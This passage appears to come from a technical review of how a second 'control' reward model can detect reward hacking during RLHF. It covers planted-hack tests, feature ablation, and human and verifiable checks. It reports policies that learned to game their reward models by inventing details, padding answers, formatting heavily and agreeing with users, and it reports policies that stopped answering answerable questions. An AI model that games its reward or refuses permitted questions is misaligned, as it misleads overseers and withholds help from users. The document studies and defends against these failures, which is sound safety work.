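| Early response | 300 | 120 (40%) | 180 |
| Late response | 200 | 180 (90%) | 180 |
| Total | 500 | 300 (60%) | 360 |

The late checkpoint wins 72% of comparisons when the control judges them, but only 40% when people do. A developer who trusted the control would therefore keep the wrong checkpoint, even though the control's overall accuracy of 60% might suggest that it is noisy but usable.

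Of the test sets in the studies above, WARM's is the closest to this because it includes summaries from policies trained with reinforcement learning. But Ramé and colleagues report only one accuracy figure for the control, covering the whole set. Razin and colleagues measured accuracy on responses from the starting policy, and they tested proxies rather than controls.

Their results nevertheless show why the source of the pairs matters. Of the five proxies, the one trained only on other models' responses was the most accurate on such responses (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7%). The proxy trained only on the policy's responses scored 63.0% on other models' responses and 66.0% on the policy's own. A developer who chose by the usual kind of benchmark, which uses other models' responses, would have picked the proxy that was least accurate on this policy's responses.

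Wen and colleagues found less benefit from using the policy's own responses. Accuracy on such pairs was a slightly worse predictor of best-of-n results than accuracy on the original benchmark pairs, and a slightly better predictor of PPO results. This may be because their reward models differed only in how many labels were swapped, so a bad one was bad on every model's responses. A proxy and a control with different pretraining are more likely to have different weaknesses.

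The quality of the responses made a bigger difference. For PPO, accuracy predicted the results best when the test compared very good responses with middling ones. For best-of-n, comparing middling responses with poor ones worked better. PPO changed the policy more, so its results depended on whether the reward model could still tell good responses apart. A control for a long reinforcement learning run should also be tested on very good responses against middling ones.

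### Testing it on whole policies

Developers could also check directly whether the control ranks policies in the same order as people do. Six policies form 15 pairs, so collecting 300 human comparisons per pair would take 4,500 labels, far fewer than a full evaluation of every checkpoint in every run would need. If the control's ranking matched people's on 13 of the 15 pairs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) would be (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73.

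The six policies should include some that were trained well past their best point. Almost any reward model can distinguish a pretrained model from a finished one, and ranking those pairs correctly would hide a failure to detect hacking.

None of the studies above used human judges to run this test on a control. Ramé and colleagues compared their control with PaLM-L, and Wen and colleagues treated reward models as the ground truth. Meta's comparisons of successive chatbots involved people, but the scores they checked came mainly from the proxy.

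### Planting a hack on purpose

A third test would create a hack that the developer already understands. The simplest version adds a point to the proxy score whenever a response contains a certain useless phrase. The policy soon learns to use the phrase, and the developer checks whether the control score stays flat or falls. This shows whether the prompts and sample sizes are good enough to detect a hack of that size. The test is easy for the control, though, because only the proxy has the flaw.

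A harder version puts the flaw in the preference labels that train both models. For example, the developer could relabel 5% of the pairs so that the padded response is always marked as preferred, then measure how much of the resulting hack the control detects. This would also show how much a larger size or different pretraining protects a control from bad labels. The random label swaps used by Ramé et al. and Wen et al. can't replace this test, because models don't learn a consistent preference from random mistakes.

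Some existing work comes close. Malik and colleagues told language models to insert subtle factual errors into some responses, then tested whether reward models preferred the accurate ones. But these weren't errors that a policy had learned to exploit. In a second robot task, Luo and colleagues put a decoy cube next to the one the robot was supposed to stack. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead a policy trained against Robometer to stack the decoy more often. In that arrangement, the robot stacked the decoy 69% of the time after training, up from 20%. In the other two, the rate fell from 18% to zero. Here too, the reward model being tested was the one used for training.

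Their prediction method could easily be adapted to controls. The developer collects responses from the starting policy and marks those that contain a suspected hack. If the proxy's average score for these is higher than its average for the responses they would replace, training will probably make the hack more common. If the control also scores the marked responses higher on average, its average score will probably rise as the hack spreads.

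In the drawer task, RoboReward-8B gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. Robometer gave them 0.61, compared with 0.32. The check would therefore have indicated, before any training, that Robometer was a poor control for RoboReward-8B. In its original form, the check gave the right prediction in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main training studies, and they made seven of these predictions before training. It used at most 512 attempts from the starting policy, while a single training run used 5,040.

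The check works only for hacks that someone has thought of and that the starting policy occasionally produces. For a hack that appears only after thousands of training steps, the developer would have to write examples by hand or take them from an earlier run that went wrong.

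## Hacking that the control misses, and false alarms

A control reward model can miss hacking when it shares an error with the proxy, because its scores can keep rising while the policy exploits that error. A developer may then release a worse policy. The control can also raise a false alarm by lowering its scores for responses that haven't got worse, which may lead the developer to discard a better policy.

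### Flaws in the labels

In WARM, the proxies, the control and the pairwise judge all depend on PaLM-L's preferences, so a flaw in those preferences can affect all three. Even a slight flaw can grow during training.

Suppose PaLM-L sees two equally good summaries, except that one contains an invented detail. It picks that one 60% of the time, because the detail makes the summary look more specific. In the Bradley-Terry model, this preference is worth log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, and both the proxy and the control learn it. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of including an invented detail by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. If 5% of the starting policy's summaries contained one, the results would be:

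| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an invented detail | 5% | 75% |
| Change in average proxy score | – | +0.28 |
| Change in average control score | – | +0.28 |
| PaLM-L's win rate for the policy over its starting point | 50% | 57% |

Everything except the count of invented details suggests an improvement. A larger control would learn the same preference.

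*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, describes a similar problem in a study of policies trained on written grading criteria. A weak grader wrongly credited more and more criteria as training went on. A strong grader did not, but judges who didn't use the criteria still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong grader had applied the criteria properly, but the criteria were flawed.

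The remedy is to train the control on different labels. A developer could pay people to label a few thousand pairs, or use a public reward model that another organisation trained on its own data. But two sets of labellers also disagree about matters of taste, so a control with different labels will probably raise more false alarms.

### Features that all the reward models like

Reward models can also share an error because they all carry a reasonable preference too far. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors in policies trained against the average score of five reward models from different pretraining runs. This proxy had reduced hacking in their other experiments, but they still found five large changes in what the policies wrote, including the lists and long summaries mentioned earlier:

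| Task | Change during training | What the training data favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant conversations | Lists rose to about 50% of answers | No visible preference for lists |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Slightly longer summaries |
| Reddit summaries | The longest stretch of text shared with the post doubled | Slightly more copying |
| News summaries | Length fell rapidly | Consistency with the article |
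| News summaries | Far fewer included numbers | Consistency with the article |

The news policies were rewarded only for factual consistency, and a short summary without figures contains fewer claims that could be wrong. This training made their summaries too short and vague, whereas training for quality made summaries too long.

Averaging five models didn't prevent these changes, because the models made the same mistake on unfamiliar text. If all five learn that slightly longer summaries are better, they all overrate summaries that are much too long, because the training data doesn't show at what length a summary stops improving.

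T5-XXL, the larger reward model used as the control, did not reveal the hacking. On assistant conversations, its average score rose from 1.50 to 2.10 when Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.05, the setting at which they counted the lists. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 1.85 to 2.04 when they weakened the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, the setting that produced the long, copied summaries. These scores come from the end of training, so they could miss a temporary dip. They also don't prove that T5-XXL rewarded lists or copying, because other improvements may have raised the scores more than lists or copying lowered them.

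T5-XXL did detect hacking when the proxy was weaker. With a single 770-million-parameter proxy, weakening the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the control score on assistant conversations from 1.83 to 1.51. With the five-model proxy, the same change raised it from 2.10 to 2.29. Averaging the five models probably removed many of the errors that T5-XXL could detect and left the ones that most reward models share. A steadily rising control score is therefore weaker evidence against hacking when the proxy combines several models.

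*HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and a hacked one. Each model preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but did poorly on at least one type of hack. When the hack was to remove expressions of doubt, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter model did so 40% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of hack.

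An easy safeguard is to track simple features of the responses at every checkpoint, such as length, the share that are lists, and the amount of copied text. If a feature moves far outside its range in the preference data, the reward models are extrapolating when they score it, and someone should read the responses even if the control score is still rising.

### Claims that a reward model can't check

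A reward model usually cannot look up facts, so a policy can gain reward by sounding knowledgeable. Wang and colleagues tested this on the Qwen and Llama policies they had trained with reinforcement learning against either a Qwen or a Llama proxy.

One set of probes contained questions about roughly 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist, such as "What were the key provisions of the Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014?" An honest answer would be that the policy can't verify that the law exists. Another set contained 300 ordinary factual questions. A Gemma 4 judge labelled the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline case.

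| Policy | Proxy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The starting policies already invented details most of the time, and after training against the Qwen proxy they did so almost every time. Policies trained against the Llama proxy invented far less, but they also stopped answering questions they could have answered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The Llama policy's correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

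Wang and colleagues then compared the scores that the proxies and the larger gold models gave to different kinds of answer. A positive number means that the bad behaviour earned a higher score:

| Comparison | Proxy score difference | Gold score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing details rather than admitting uncertainty: starting policies, Qwen proxy | +0.46 to +0.73 | −1.12 to −0.80 |
| The same: starting policies, Llama proxy | 0.00 to +0.56 | −1.12 to −0.80 |
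| The same: Qwen policy trained against the Llama proxy | −0.59 to −0.47 | −0.67 to −0.26 |
| Accepting a user's wrong suggestion rather than rejecting it: all policies | −0.21 to +0.18 | −1.43 to −0.40 |

The gold models, which are stronger than the proxies, consistently gave lower scores to responses with invented details, while the Qwen proxy gave them higher scores. The gold models also gave lower scores to sycophantic responses, meaning those that agreed with a user's mistake, but sycophancy made little difference to either proxy's score.

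This is encouraging for the use of a larger control, but size may not be the reason. The gold models were larger than the proxies and had also been trained on different preference data. The proxies were trained on pairs that the gold models had labelled, yet they didn't learn the gold models' penalty for sycophancy, probably because few of those pairs involved a user's mistake. A control trained on the same pairs, as in WARM, might not learn it either, whatever its size.

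### Faults that the usual prompts don't reveal

Even a control that dislikes invented details may not reveal them if the evaluation prompts rarely invite them. Suppose 1% of a developer's prompts ask about something that doesn't exist, and the control scores an invented answer 1 standard deviation below an honest one. If the policy goes from inventing details on 83% of those prompts to 97%, the control's average over all the prompts falls by

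0.01 × 0.14 × 1 = 0.0014 standard deviations.

With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 0.045, so nobody would notice the change. On 300 prompts that all ask about nonexistent things, the same change lowers the average by 0.14. The standard error there is about 0.058, so the fall is detectable, though not by a wide margin.

The prompts in Wang and colleagues' main evaluation rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions. This may partly explain why the gold score levelled off instead of falling, even though the policies were getting worse at handling facts.

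A developer should therefore keep small sets of probe prompts and report the control's score on each set separately. The sets also need to complement each other. For example, the policies trained against the Llama proxy look greatly improved when tested just on questions about nonexistent things, and only the ordinary factual questions show that they had stopped answering almost everything.

The control measures gains from the starting policy, so it also can't reveal a fault that was present from the start and didn't grow. Sycophancy was such a fault. The gold models penalized it, but among answers that chose either the right or the wrong option, the effect of a wrong suggestion stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting level in every combination of policy and proxy. Wang and colleagues suggest that training increases behaviour the proxy rewards, while behaviour the proxy merely fails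 to detect stays about the same.

### How the control can raise a false alarm

The control may raise a false alarm by penalizing a harmless change of style. *reward-lens* (2026), a set of tools for studying reward models, includes a small comparison of two public ones, Skywork and ArmoRM. Skywork gave lower scores to confident or heavily formatted answers, while ArmoRM gave them higher scores. The test used only two pairs of answers for each feature, so it is only an illustration. If ArmoRM were the proxy and Skywork the control, a policy that simply added headings could raise the proxy score and lower the control score, which is the usual sign of hacking, even if readers didn't mind the headings.

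Unfamiliar wording might have a similar effect. If a control favours text to which its base model assigns high probability, as Wang and colleagues' proxies did, its score could fall when a policy adopts less probable wording, whether or not the responses are worse. A developer can check by calculating each response's probability under the control's base model, then comparing the control's scores for early and late responses of similar probability. If most of the fall disappears, unfamiliar wording is a plausible cause.

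The policy may also write answers that are too good for the control to recognise. For example, if most short proofs in the control's training data were incomplete, the control could give a policy lower scores as it learns to write short, correct proofs. This risk grows as the policy becomes more capable than the control, and in WARM the two were probably about the same size.

Simple statistics such as response length can also raise false alarms. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, responses grew longer in all four combinations of policy and proxy. Among responses to the same prompt, doubling the length was associated with a gold score about 0.04 standard deviations higher for the Qwen policies and about 0.04 lower for the Llama policies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Qwen policies were adding useful detail while the Llama policies were padding. The correlations are small, but a developer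 who treated all growth in length as hacking would have been wrong about some of it.

These explanations predict different results from further tests:

| Possible cause of a fall in the control score | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is exploiting the proxy | People compare responses from the control's peak with later ones | People prefer the earlier responses |
| The control dislikes a harmless style | Remove the style and score the responses again | The control score recovers, but people like both versions equally |
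| The wording is unfamiliar to the control | Compare responses that its base model finds equally probable | Most of the fall disappears, and people don't prefer the earlier responses |
| The answers are too good for the control | Score answers to hard problems with known solutions | Correct answers get no higher scores than wrong ones |

More than one cause can be present at once. A policy might write better answers, format them in a way the control scores lower, and pad them.

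### Removing one feature and scoring again

Wang and colleagues wrote eight automatic rules to measure how much individual habits contributed to hacking. Each rule deleted one habit and left the rest of the text unchanged. The rules covered formatting, repeated sentences, restating the prompt, template phrases, self-evaluation, concluding summaries, disclaimers and lists of resources.

They scored each response before and after deleting the habit. The drop in the gap between the scores (proxy minus gold) shows how much unearned reward the habit carried. Dividing the average drop by the average rise in the gap since the start of training gives the habit's share of that rise. For example, if the gap has risen by 0.80 during training and removing the formatting lowers it by 0.28, formatting accounts for 0.28 / 0.80, or 35%, of the rise.

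That was the actual share for the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy. Formatting accounted for 8% when the Llama policy was trained against the same proxy, and at most 4% when either policy was trained against the Llama proxy. A rule that formatting is a hack would therefore have been useful for the first combination and nearly useless for the others.

The share also changed during training. For the Qwen policy and proxy, it rose from −20% at step 100 to 35% at step 600. The negative share means that formatting raised the gold score more than the proxy score at step 100. The early formatting may have made answers easier to read, while the later formatting mostly earned reward from the proxy.

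A developer without a gold model can apply the same method to the control. Here is an invented case in which the control score has fallen by 0.50 since its peak, and the developer removes the formatting from both sets of responses:

| Responses | Control score, original | Control score, formatting removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak checkpoint | 1.20 | 1.25 | +0.05 |
| Late checkpoint | 0.70 | 1.15 | +0.45 |

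Without formatting, the control score falls by only 0.10, so formatting accounts for 0.40 of the original fall. The peak responses need rewriting too, because they may already contain some of the same formatting.

This shows what caused the fall, but not whether the formatting is bad. To find out, people can compare the formatted and plain versions of the same late responses. If they like both equally, most of the fall was a false alarm, but if they prefer the plain versions, the control was right.

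To decide which habits to test, Wang and colleagues collected 228 pairs of responses with nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy scores. They had a language model describe the differences and grouped the descriptions into 25 categories. The responses with higher proxy scores tended to have more formatting, bulleted key points, concluding summaries, lists of outside resources and disclaimers. A developer could also search for pairs with similar control scores but very different proxy scores, though this would miss any habit that the control and the proxy both overrate.

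Automatic deletion works only for visible habits. No simple rule can delete an invented fact and leave an honest answer in its place. All eight rules together accounted for 6% to 30% of the rent in the reinforcement learning runs, and adding an estimate for length raised the total to about half at most.

### Checks that settle a disagreement

The most direct way to settle a disputed fall is to have people compare responses from the peak checkpoint and a late one without knowing which is which, as in the test of a control described earlier. With 400 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. If the late checkpoint wins 40% of the time, it is very likely worse. If it wins 52%, the developer can rule out a large decline but not a small one.

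The prompts should be a random sample. Choosing the responses whose control scores fell most would show what the control penalizes, but it would exaggerate how much the policy as a whole had changed. The raters also need enough time and information to check facts. Otherwise they may rate confident, made-up answers too highly, as a reward model does.

For specialised subjects, the raters may need to be experts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared its automatic graders with medical and science experts. The three models on its reference panel scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and fails. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader used in training, scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. The panel models were only slightly better, and the paper treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than as ground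 truth. The graded answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so agreement with experts could be lower on answers from a policy that has learned to hack its reward.

Tasks with verifiable answers, such as maths problems with known solutions, coding problems with tests, and factual questions with an answer key, take less work to evaluate because a program can check them. If the control score falls but accuracy holds steady, the policy hasn't lost those abilities, and the two reward models are probably scoring style differently. If accuracy falls, something has gone wrong, whatever the control score does. The 300 factual questions in Wang and colleagues' study would have caught the Llama policy's drop from 35% to 2% without any reward model.

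Tasks with a single correct answer can't reveal all reward hacking, because few requests have such an answer. For example, a policy can learn to pad its emails without getting worse at maths.

A judge from another model family can provide a second check on responses to open-ended requests, ideally one that had no part in producing the preference labels. But a different judge can still have the same biases as the one used in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biased training judges towards features such as certain words or self-praise. Policies that exploited these biases got worse at the tasks they had trained on, but some hardly declined on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers. The paper suggests that the comparing model may have favoured the same features.

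When a pairwise judge and an answer key disagree about a factual task, the developer should trust the key. If two independent judges disagree about an open-ended task, people will have to decide.

### Hacks that nobody has named

The strongest argument for a control is that it can detect a hack without anyone knowing what the hack is. A rule that counts lists detects only lists, whereas a control score can fall because of a behavior no one has thought of. For instance, Ramé and colleagues saw the control score collapse in WARM without first identifying what the policies had learned to exploit.

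Policies can find new hacks after a developer fixes the old ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) used examples of hacks from one training run to train a new reward model. The new model was about as accurate on test data as the original. When a policy trained against it, the reward rose throughout, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark, rose and then fell, as in the earlier run. The hacks were mostly different from the original ones, so a checklist based on the first run would have missed many of them, but MindEval still showed the decline.

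Detectors trained on known hacks have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained detectors on one type of hack and tested them on others. It reports AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random hacked response as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detection carried over fairly well between sycophancy and excessive length, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and cheating on coding tasks.

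Like a control, an AI agent that audits training runs can detect hacking without being told which hack to look for. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which such an agent, without seeing the judge that supplied the reward, flagged all six runs in which hacking had occurred. The experimenters had planted the judge's biases, and six runs are too few to give a reliable detection rate. An agent can also describe what looks wrong, whereas a control gives only a number. The two would work well together, with the control scoring every checkpoint and the agent reading the responses from checkpoints where the score changes direction.
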